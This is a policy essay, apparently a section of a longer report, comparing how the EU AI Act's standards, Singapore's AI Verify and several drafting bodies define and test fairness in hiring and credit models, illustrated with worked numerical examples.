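None of these steps settles whether 0.75 is good enough. The firm might conclude that the remaining gap reflects experience the job really requires, record its reasons and declare that the model complies. A national market surveillance authority could disagree, demand the documentation, order the firm to correct or withdraw the model, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These sanctions are far more serious than New York's penalties, but the authority first has to notice the problem.

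Applicants are poorly placed to help it do so. The database entry contains the declaration and the instructions for use. The instructions should describe the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate", but the full test results stay with the firm. Applicants in Europe may therefore see only that the firm considers its tool compliant, whereas those in New York may at least find a published impact ratio.

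### Drafts, delays and new dates

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which both bodies also missed. The current request expires on 28 February 2027.

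The standards that matter most for fairness are at different stages. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Document | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

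Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, already listed EN 18286 as published in July, but the Parliament's researchers date its publication to October. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 after the European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because that standard and the Act define risk differently.

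In February 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had not cited any standard for the Act. The Parliament's October briefing reports that EN 18286 has been published but mentions no citation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission starts its review only after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard. A firm that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. The presumption would then cover the firm's quality management but not bias in its model.

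Providers will need several standards to cover the whole Act. JTC 21 is preparing a report that explains how they fit together, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In a 2025 working paper, the Council of the EU counts the standards on quality management and risk management among the "foundational" ones and treats those on datasets and bias as supplements.

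The draft on bias, described in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, covers more than Article 10 because it includes bias caused by the design of the algorithm. But it also refers to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" (the deployer is the organisation that uses the system), a phrase that doesn't mention applicants or borrowers. The drafters can't ignore prohibited discrimination because the draft still has to serve the Act, but a provider's own specification is a weak reference point for finding such discrimination.

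Choosing measures of bias seems to have been difficult. James Davenport, who convenes one of JTC 21's working groups, outlined a draft on bias in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, and marked the part on measures "help welcomed". JTC 21 could draw on ISO/IEC TS 12791, which lets an organisation set its own acceptance criteria. CEN and CENELEC already have a version of that document, but *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, points out that it is a technical specification, not a standard.

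In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) shortened the procedure. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can publish it without a final vote, and the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. They describe the change as exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that the accelerated drafts include those on datasets and bias, and that critics think a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps weaken consensus. Even if someone objects during the enquiry that the bias standard uses the wrong fairness measure, providers could therefore still rely on that measure until the next version.

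The missing standards have also delayed the law's requirements for high-risk systems. These were due to apply to Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products.

Systems already on sale when the rules take effect have longer to comply. If the hiring firm first sells the engineering model in November 2027, before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A firm with a biased model therefore has a reason to launch early and avoid redesigning it, though equality law still applies to the employers who use it.

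### capAI, a procedure for the draft law

A provider that wants to prepare before the standards are ready has to find or invent a procedure. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg, Taddeo and colleagues, 2022) offered one while the Act was still a proposal. It divides a system's life into design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. At each stage, the organisation reviews its practices against the proposed Act and its own stated values.

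The process produces three documents. The internal review protocol records the whole assessment and stays confidential, although the organisation may have to disclose it in a legal dispute. A summary datasheet supplies the information for the EU's public database. An optional external scorecard gives customers and others an overview of the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

Floridi and colleagues recognise that "equality of opportunity" and "equality of outcome" can conflict. They warn that this uncertainty allows "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles justify what it already does. They propose making the organisation state how it resolved each trade-off. The hiring firm would have to write down that it chose, say, equal true positive rates over equal selection rates, and its auditors could then question the choice.

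This is better than leaving the choice unstated, but the firm can still choose the measure on which its model does best. Outsiders may never learn of the choice if it appears only in the confidential protocol. Floridi and colleagues describe the assessment as independent, but the organisation can carry out the internal review itself. Anyone using capAI today would also need to update it, because it follows the proposal rather than the law as adopted and amended.

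### Can a threshold capture equality law?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that EU equality law depends too much on context to become a fixed numerical test. They focus on indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A court has to decide what counts as a disadvantage, whom to compare, how large the difference must be and whether the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU's Court of Justice has answered these questions case by case and has never set a general threshold.

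The Seymour-Smith case of 1999 concerned a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met, for a ratio of 0.89. The Court did not think that these figures, on their face, showed a considerable difference. But it added that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. A test that applies a single cut-off to one quarter's results would miss a smaller but persistent gap.

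Wachter and her co-authors do not reject statistics. They propose that developers report a measure called conditional demographic disparity, and that judges decide what it means in each case. A demographic disparity exists if a group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people selected. The conditional version makes the comparison within categories, such as types of job, and then takes an average weighted by the size of each category. Suppose an employer uses a tool to fill two kinds of job:

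| Job | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 400 | 50 of 100 |
| Office | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 |
| Both | 210 of 500 | 90 of 500 |

Overall, women make up 410 of the 700 people rejected (59%) but only 90 of the 300 selected (30%). The impact ratio is 0.18 ÷ 0.42 = 0.43. The conditional disparity is zero because, within each job, women make up the same share of rejected and selected applicants (20% for warehouse jobs and 80% for office jobs). The overall gap arises because most women applied for the jobs that were harder to get.

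Comparing applicants within each job seems fair if women simply preferred office work, but it hides discrimination if the employer's advertising steered them away from the warehouse. The formula can't determine which categories to use, so someone has to make that legal and moral judgement before calculating anything.

The European Commission's criteria for reviewing standards say that a standard should "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and should avoid interpreting the law. Its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an "objectively verifiable" way. A bias standard that offered a choice of fairness measures would struggle to rule out arbitrary choices. One that required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 would be clear and reproducible, but would come close to interpreting what counts as discrimination.

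Legally, a threshold in a standard would apply only to the AI Act and leave courts free to judge discrimination as before, which is one reply to Wachter and her co-authors. But firms might well treat the threshold as the definition of fairness, as many readers of New York's audits do with the four-fifths rule. If the standard leaves out a threshold, the provider has to make the choice instead.

A better solution is to standardise the measurement and leave the final judgement open. A standard could require every provider of hiring tools to report selection rates and error rates for each group, overall and within each type of job, with margins of error and a written justification for any large gap. An assessor could check all of this, and a court or authority could use the figures without being bound by a cut-off. The standard would still have to define a "large" gap, but a provider whose tool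 exceeded that threshold would have to explain the gap and would not automatically fail.

### Private drafters and public rights

Even such a standard would contain choices about rights made by private bodies. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in standardisation, because following a standard is usually the cheapest and safest way to comply. Standards bodies have much less experience with fundamental rights than with technical matters such as electrical safety. Voters do not elect these bodies, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards.

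In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory took a related complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint relied on two Court of Justice judgments. In James Elliott Construction (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), it held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The group wanted the same openness during drafting, including disclosure of meeting minutes and the affiliations of the committee's experts.

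The European Commission replied that it supervises the process from start to finish. It writes the request, and seven of its officials are registered to observe JTC 21's meetings but do not take part in the drafting. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard. Member states and the Parliament can formally object to a cited one, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

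These controls are substantial, but they work better for rejecting a bad standard than for choosing between two defensible ones. The Commission checks that a standard matches the law, and says it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". If the committee required equal true positive rates instead of equal selection rates, the Commission would have little ground to object, because Article 10 is compatible with either measure. The committee would have chosen whose interests count, but the Commission would treat that choice as technical content.

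The public would also find it hard to learn how the committee reached that choice. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the 2024 judgment gives nobody a right to see them. People could read the chosen measure in the cited standard without knowing which alternatives the committee rejected, or why.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman asked whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how.

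The decision is a good answer to the charge that nobody supervises the standards bodies, but it leaves open whether they should be choosing fairness measures at all. Under the Act, the Commission can instead write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. A public institution would then make the choice. In February 2026, the Commission had no plans to use this power, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

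## Singapore's AI Verify: testing against principles without a pass mark

AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, is a voluntary framework and free software toolkit for testing AI systems against 11 ethical principles. A company that uses it gets a report, not a certificate, and the report sets no limit on how unequally a system may treat different groups. New York's disclosure rule sets no limit either, but it prescribes the metric, whereas AI Verify lets the company choose it. Singapore has since begun to accredit firms that test AI, but AI Verify still does not certify AI systems.

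### The checklist and the technical tests

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission and its media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), released a trial version of AI Verify in May 2022. They had consulted companies such as DBS Bank, Google and Singapore Airlines, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The code became open source in June 2023, and IMDA now runs the project with the foundation, its non-profit subsidiary.

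AI Verify's principles are transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and benefit to society and the environment. For each principle, the company works through process checks, each of which lists a desired outcome, a step towards it and the evidence needed to show that the company took that step. One fairness check in the 2023 version recommends consulting affected communities on how to define fairness, and the evidence is correspondence with them. The company marks each check "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A "yes" requires documents, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, but a company may assess itself, and then no outsider has to read them.

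AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers an imaginary company with a credit model. Of 85 process checks, the company answers "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. It still receives a report, with a warning about possible risks wherever it answered "no". The summary lists a technical test as failed only if it "failed to complete".

AI Verify's technical tests cover only explainability, robustness and fairness. The user loads the model and test data, and the toolkit compares the model's outputs for different inputs. The explainability test ranks the features that most affect predictions. The robustness test alters the inputs and measures how far accuracy falls.

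In the sample, accuracy falls from 50% to 26%, which the report calls a large drop. But the one altered applicant it shows has an age of 0 and a gender value of about 233,601, changed from 1. The foundation warns that the method was designed for images and is not well tested on tabular data. A drop in accuracy on applicants altered this way reveals little about how the model would treat real applicants.

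### A fairness test, step by step

The user first selects one or more protected characteristics and supplies test data with known outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid. The next step is to choose among the fairness metrics, since AI Verify Foundation acknowledges in its guide that no system can satisfy them all. The toolkit provides a decision tree, adapted from an earlier one called Aequitas, with three questions:

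1. Does fairness here mean equal representation, avoiding wrong predictions or making correct ones?
2. Which matters more, for instance that qualified people get the opportunity or that unqualified people do not?
3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

The user can select up to three aims and has to document why. In the foundation's hiring example, the user cares most about correct predictions and qualified candidates getting the job, and a human makes the final decision. The tree then leads to the gap in true positive rates.

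Suppose a hiring firm follows the same path with test data on 600 men, of whom 200 are suitable for the job, and 400 women, of whom 100 are suitable. Its model recommends 160 suitable and 40 unsuitable men, and 70 suitable and 10 unsuitable women. The same predictions produce very different figures:

| Measure | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (suitable people recommended) | 0.80 | 0.70 | Gap of 0.10 |
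| False positive rate (unsuitable people recommended) | 0.10 | 0.03 | Gap of 0.07 |
| Positive predictive value (recommended people who are suitable) | 0.80 | 0.875 | Gap of 0.075 |
| Negative predictive value (rejected people who are unsuitable) | 0.900 | 0.906 | Gap of 0.006 |
| Selection rate | 0.33 | 0.20 | Impact ratio of 0.60 |

The firm would report a gap of 0.10. If it had answered that it mainly wanted to keep unsuitable people out and relied heavily on the model, the tree would probably have led it to negative predictive value. It would then have reported a gap of 0.006, although its model recommends women at only 60% of the rate for men.

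In the sample report, the imaginary company chooses two metrics, including the false discovery rate, which is the share of people placed in a predicted class who do not belong there. This rate differs between the genders by 0.04 for one class and 0.01 for the other. The report gives close to zero as the ideal gap, and recommends no further action if the gap is "considered negligible and acceptable by the Company". Otherwise, the company can review its data, adjust the model or correct its outputs.

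Race and age are also among the eight features that drive the sample model's predictions, but the company tested only for gender. The report labels the two groups "gender:0" and "gender:1", so a reader can't tell which is which. It also gives no margins of error.

Some of the foundation's definitions are wrong or misleading. Both the guide and the sample report swap two error rates, defining the false negative rate as the share of errors among actual negatives and the false positive rate as the share among actual positives. The guide also defines "disparate impact" as a ratio of the numbers of positive predictions in each group. Taken literally, this would give the hiring firm 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4 instead of 0.6, because fewer women applied. The software may well calculate these metrics correctly, but a user who relies on the definitions could choose the wrong metric or misread the result.

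### The case for reporting without certifying

According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), AI Verify does not define ethical standards, so no system passes or fails. It is meant to verify a company's claims about its system's performance. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said in MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* that the framework would help businesses be more open about their use of AI and so increase public trust. Customers, regulators and the public would have to decide for themselves whether the results are good enough.

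A company can largely choose what its AI Verify report shows. It chooses the protected characteristics, the metric and the test data, and decides whether any gap between groups is acceptable. A decision tree selects a metric based on the company's answers, but the company can reset the tree and answer again if it dislikes the result. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* lets the report show either the selected metrics or all of them.

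There are some safeguards. The sample report lists all the metrics in an annex, so a careful reader of the hiring firm's report could find the less flattering figures there. Only an unmodified report that follows the framework may be called an AI Verify Report. The 2025 checklist, also titled *AI Verify Testing Framework*, recommends sharing such reports with stakeholders. But the framework is voluntary, so a company can keep bad results private.

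The best reply to this objection is that Singapore needed to learn how to test AI before it could set sensible rules. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the foundation describes the science of AI testing as "nascent", with significant gaps. To set a mandatory threshold in 2022, the government would have had to choose a fairness measure for many different uses with little experience of testing any of them. A voluntary tool lets companies and testers gain that experience, and Teo invited them to help build international standards with it. The strange results of the robustness test suggest it was too early to require that test for a certificate.

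The reply is less convincing for fairness in a credit or hiring model. Anyone with the right data can calculate a true positive rate, but someone still has to decide which gap between groups matters and how large it may be, and more testing can only inform that decision.

AI Verify could have companies commit to their own fairness thresholds in advance without setting a pass mark itself. One process check in the 2023 version already calls for evidence that the company monitors "threshold violations of fairness metrics" after launch, so a company that answers "yes" should have a threshold. If the report printed that threshold beside the measured gap, readers could at least see whether the company had met its own standard. ISO/IEC TS 12791 goes further by requiring organisations to set and justify their thresholds before they evaluate a system.

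The framework has moved away from fixed limits in at least one place. The 2023 version included a statistical formula for deciding whether a model gives consistent results across repeated tests. The 2025 version only requires results to fall within "the accepted limits of the AI system owner". The change is understandable, because the new version also covers generative AI, whose answers normally vary, but it lets the company set another of its own pass marks. The revision also increased the number of process checks from 85 to 106 but cut those on fairness from ten to six.

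### From tables to chatbots

The foundation has mapped its framework to others so that companies can reuse their work. It published a mapping to the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute, in 2023, and another to NIST's guidance on generative AI in 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) maps the framework to ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it pairs that standard's controls on staff roles and the reporting of concerns with AI Verify's checks on accountability.

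A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has to go to a certifier. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) announced a programme to accredit such certifiers from February that year.

The original toolkit was of little use for chatbots because it compares predictions with known answers. In May 2024 the foundation launched Project Moonshot, a separate tool that tests applications built on large language models with set questions and supports red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. One question, whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken, tests the application's knowledge of Singapore's food.

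In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how such testing works in practice. It paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations from ten industries, including finance and healthcare, according to TechNode Global. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or about to be, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. Testers examined the whole application, not just the underlying model, and did not audit the organisation's procedures, so the pilot tested much of what an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can leave out.

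The foundation gives two reasons why applications are harder to test than models. First, the risk depends on context, since an invented answer that an internal helpdesk could tolerate might be dangerous in a hospital. Second, applications are more complex because they combine the model with an organisation's own data and systems, any of which can fail. Testers also found that they could not automate the work and needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to an article published by Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB).

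This finding supports the foundation's caution about pass marks for generative AI. If experts have to design the tests for each application and interpret the answers, two competent testers could easily reach different results for the same chatbot. A common pass mark would mean little until testers agreed on a method.

### Guidance, then accredited testers

IMDA used the pilot's lessons to draft a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and presented the draft in May 2025 in *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications*. The kit came out in January 2026 (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). It consists of voluntary guidelines on five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts. It covers how to choose tests, assess whether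 results meet thresholds and report confidence intervals, which the 2023 sample report lacked.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The Edge Singapore reported in 2026 that it had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. Regulators may observe, but a participant can decline their involvement. The foundation does not expect regulators to tell participants whether an application complies with the law.

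Singapore is also trying to turn its methods into an international standard. In April 2026 Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, announced a proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise benchmark tests and red teaming for generative AI. The proposal builds on AI Verify and the starter kit, and is some evidence that voluntary testing can lead to firmer rules. But its aim is to make results reproducible and comparable, not to decide what result is good enough.

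In May 2026 the foundation announced a programme to accredit testing firms, because businesses had no clear definition of a qualified tester, according to EDB (2026). The foundation named the first five on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that each accreditation covers specific kinds of test and lasts one year. On the same day, IMDA launched another starter kit, for AI agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Testers using it examine the steps an agent takes as well as its final output.

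The criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. They do not mention independence from clients, although accreditation is normally meant to cover impartiality. The foundation charges applicants no fee, so it has no financial reason to approve them, but at least one applicant, Resaro, is among its nine premier members, alongside companies such as Google and Microsoft.

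The programme accredits testers, not AI systems. It covers technical tests of generative AI applications, so it does not apply to conventional credit or hiring models like those above. The foundation warns that a test by an accredited firm does not guarantee that a system is safe and does not cover later changes to it. The organisation buying the system remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

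## Who writes the criteria

The people who draft a scheme's criteria choose which meaning of fairness an assessor will enforce, or leave that choice to the applicant. Most of them are technical experts, and many work for companies that the criteria will affect. They are good at finding ways a system can fail and at making vague requirements checkable. But they have no special authority to decide whose interests come first when two fairness measures conflict, and the people affected by the result rarely have a vote.

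### How the drafting methods differ

Suppose a scheme for hiring tools needs a criterion on unequal treatment. Some drafters want an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Others want equal true positive rates, so that suitable men and women have the same chance of an interview. The drafting method affects who takes part in this dispute and how it ends.

| Method | Who takes part | How disagreement ends | What outsiders can usually see |
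|---|---|---|---|
| Invited focus group | People the organiser chooses | Discussion, after which the chair or editor settles the text | The final text |
| Delphi rounds | Experts the organiser chooses | Repeated anonymous answers, until they converge or the organiser stops | The spread of answers, without names |
| Formal consensus committee | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | Negotiation, then votes by the national bodies | The draft during the public enquiry, and the final standard |
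| Government drafting | Officials, with comments from anyone | The agency decides | Successive drafts and sometimes the comments |
| Open volunteer drafting | Anyone who volunteers | The organisation that owns the criteria has the last word | The final criteria, and as much of the discussion as the organisation publishes |

Members of a focus group can build on one another's ideas, as those in IEEE's group did in its 16 workshops on bias. But the organiser can largely determine the result by choosing who takes part, and a confident speaker can sway the others.

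The Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s, is meant to remove that pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This works less well when the experts disagree about values. Suppose six of them would accept a gap of 2 percentage points in true positive rates, six would accept 20, and nobody changes their answer. The median is 11, which none of them supports.

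When a government body writes the criteria, voters and courts can hold it to account. Industry lobbying still narrowed New York City's rules, but anyone could see the narrowing by comparing the successive drafts and reading the public comments.

### What "consensus" means

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group of stakeholders. Drafters have to consider everyone's views and try to reconcile conflicting arguments, but they do not need unanimity. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, use the same definition.

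In a working group, the convenor, who runs the meetings, normally has to judge whether an objection is substantial and whether the objector represents an important interest. If the group's only consumer expert insists on equal true positive rates, the convenor could treat that as opposition from an important interest or as one person's dissent.

Agreement can also look broader than it is. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that complained to the European Ombudsman, that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions at one meeting all had the same line manager.

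Countries vote on a standard after it has been drafted. In ISO, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC weight each country's vote by population, according to *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025). Their members must then adopt the standard unchanged, including any fairness measure they voted against, and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

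During the public enquiry, anyone in a member country may comment on the draft without joining the national standards body, as ETUC, the European trade union confederation, explains. Commenting does not give them a vote, however, and by that stage the committee has already chosen its measure.

### Who sits on the committees

JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act standards, does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct one for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users described as involved, and found a few more through sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%).

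This partial list relies largely on what people wrote about themselves, and the researchers could not confirm everyone's membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the committee's size at the time at more than 200 experts. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure above 300, so the search may have missed half the members. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect a bias in who reports membership. That seems optimistic, because consultants, for example, have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work.

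The European Commission's position has also changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry made up the majority of the experts, although it had no official statistics. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on an internal platform.

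The two counts may be compatible. If "independents" includes consultants, the equivalent figure in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample is 89 of 143, or 62%. The counts would then differ mostly in how they classify consultants, who do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. Readers can't check this on the committee's platform, because it lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

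Headcounts are also a poor measure of power. National delegations vote, while the EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment do not. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at the national committees that publish their members and found that civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 people on the British one. An official on another national committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text.

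Groups without a vote still have some influence. The small-business organisation convenes the working group responsible for the risk-management standard, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but these grants have to cover all their work on standards, not just AI.

India publishes more. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee* names the members of the national AI committee, which is separate from the telecoms body that wrote the fairness score. The table has 43 entries:

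| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Academic institutions | 7 |
| Central ministries and departments | 6 |
| Experts in a personal capacity | 6 |
| Industry | 5 |
| Industry associations | 3 |
| Research organisations | 2 |
| "Technologists" | 2 |
| State government | 1 |
| Consumer groups | 0 |
| Unclassified | 11 |

The categories understate industry's presence. Seven of the 11 unclassified entries are companies, including Google India, Hewlett Packard and Schneider Electric, and adding them would raise the industry total from five to 12. Eight of the 11 are "special invitees", who may have fewer rights than full members. One expert listed in a personal capacity is also listed as representing the software company Infosys. Outsiders can see this only because the Bureau of Indian Standards publishes names and affiliations, which CEN and CENELEC do not. Under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct,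 participants are not to reveal who else took part without consent.

### ForHumanity's yes-or-no criteria

ForHumanity, a non-profit founded in 2016, opens the drafting of its criteria to volunteers. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) reports more than 1,500 contributors. They write separate sets of criteria for different laws, including the AI Act, data protection law and New York's bias-audit law. ForHumanity wants governments to approve the criteria and accredited certifiers to apply them.

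An auditor can give only two answers to each criterion, compliant or non-compliant. This avoids a problem with the German specification, in which clean electricity can make up for having no fairness metric. But what counts as compliance depends on the verb:

- **Shall** marks a requirement, and an applicant that does not meet it fails.
- **Should** marks a recommendation. The applicant complies if it either follows the recommendation or documents that it has accepted the risk of not following it, and why.
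- **May** marks a free choice. The applicant complies by recording what it chose, with the pros and cons.

Suppose a criterion said that a firm *should* consult job applicants before setting a limit on unequal selection rates. A firm that consulted them would comply, and so would one that wrote a memo explaining why it had not. An auditor could reliably mark both as compliant, but the certificate would not show which firm had consulted applicants.

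The manual lists six kinds of evidence: contracts, correspondence, internal records, procedure manuals, public disclosures and physical testing. Physical testing can mean watching a process, running a technical test or reading records of earlier events. As with IEEE's criteria, most of the evidence consists of documents.

ForHumanity is stricter about conflicts of interest. A firm that helps a client prepare for an audit may not audit the same client within 12 months, and an auditor may not sell its audit clients any other services. Auditors give a verdict without coaching the applicant on how to pass.

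The separation does not apply to ForHumanity itself, which writes the criteria, trains and certifies the auditors for a fee, and licenses the certifiers. If an auditor or applicant believes a criterion is wrong, the executive director answers the appeal and may consult a small committee of ForHumanity's fellows. Anyone can help draft the criteria, but ForHumanity controls the result. Open entry also lets companies send staff to volunteer during working hours, which most job applicants can't do.

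ForHumanity leaves the choice of values to others. It supports gender equality, but it will draft criteria that omit this principle for a country whose laws and shared morals do not include it. This respects the authority of governments, but a certificate from one country may not cover discrimination that would be illegal in another. Within the law, the applicant's own ethics committee makes many of the remaining moral choices. In a small firm, one officer can take the committee's place, provided the audit report notes the added risk.

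### The EU expert group and its red lines

The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines in 2018 and 2019. Its 52 members included ethicists, lawyers, machine learning researchers, trade unionists and company representatives. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, credits the group with unusually open working methods. It published a draft for comment after about half a year of writing. After releasing the final guidelines, it tested their assessment list through two surveys and 50 interviews with companies, each lasting a day. The guidelines' seven requirements later shaped the obligations in the proposed AI Act.

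The group's most serious disagreement was about prohibitions. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, described it in a 2019 newspaper article. He and a colleague had to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, other members, many of them from industry, resisted the term, and the group dropped some of the red lines, weakened others and called those that remained "critical concerns". Metzinger accused the Commission of "ethics washing", though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

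The December 2018 draft was more open about disagreement than most documents of this kind. It recorded that the expert members had not agreed on how serious these concerns were, and it included a request for public comment.

Stix lists several criticisms of the group, including the obscured red lines, the shortage of ethicists and the influence of industry. She suggests that the Commission could directly appoint underrepresented organisations, such as the European Network Against Racism, instead of relying on open calls. More ethicists might have made a stronger case for the red lines, but a group that needs broad agreement will tend to soften any prohibition that a large faction opposes. The EU's legislators could settle the matter by majority vote, and the AI Act bans some forms of social scoring outright.

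### What panels do well and badly

Structured expert elicitation is the study of how to get reliable judgements from groups of experts. In a 1999 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups gave better answers than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, worse in one and similar in two. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another method, which tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well.

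These methods suit the factual parts of a criterion. Suppose one expert predicts that a hiring tool will have a gap of 8 percentage points in true positive rates, another predicts 15, and a trial measures 9. The organiser then has a reason to give the first expert's next forecast more weight. But if the experts disagree about whether a gap of 9 points is acceptable, no trial can show which of them is right, so the organiser has no basis for weighting their judgments.

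Some of the most detailed practical lessons come from Z-Inspection, a process in which teams of unpaid experts assess a particular AI system. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) reviews four assessments in healthcare and one in environmental monitoring. The teams judged systems rather than writing certification criteria, but they faced similar problems in turning broad principles into specific findings.

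Teams of 10 to 20 people worked best. One team had more than 40 experts, who found over 50 issues, too many to merge by hand. The organisers also learned to let each discipline write its own preliminary report before seeing the others', which kept one group's view from influencing the rest. A focus group that drafts criteria could easily use the same method.

The teams also benefited from recording disagreements. While they were helping design a skin cancer detection tool for dermatologists, two well-argued expert opinions conflicted. The open discussion led the tool's owners to reconsider its main goal. If the panel had published only an agreed text, the owners might have missed the problem.

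How experts matched an issue to the EU guidelines' seven requirements depended strongly on their backgrounds. Vetter and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, and it does help to discover problems, but it would be a weakness in a certification scheme because two assessors could file the same fault under different criteria. System owners also tended to control the account of how their system would affect people, so the teams asked them for specific claims with evidence.

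Involving affected people remained difficult. Vetter and colleagues list representatives of affected populations among the roles a team needs, and patients' representatives filled this role in the medical cases. Yet their example of an efficient 15-person team includes three technical experts and two ethicists but no place specifically for affected people. They say more experimentation is needed on whether and how to involve affected people. The evidence is also limited because the people who developed and used the process evaluated it themselves, without a comparison group.

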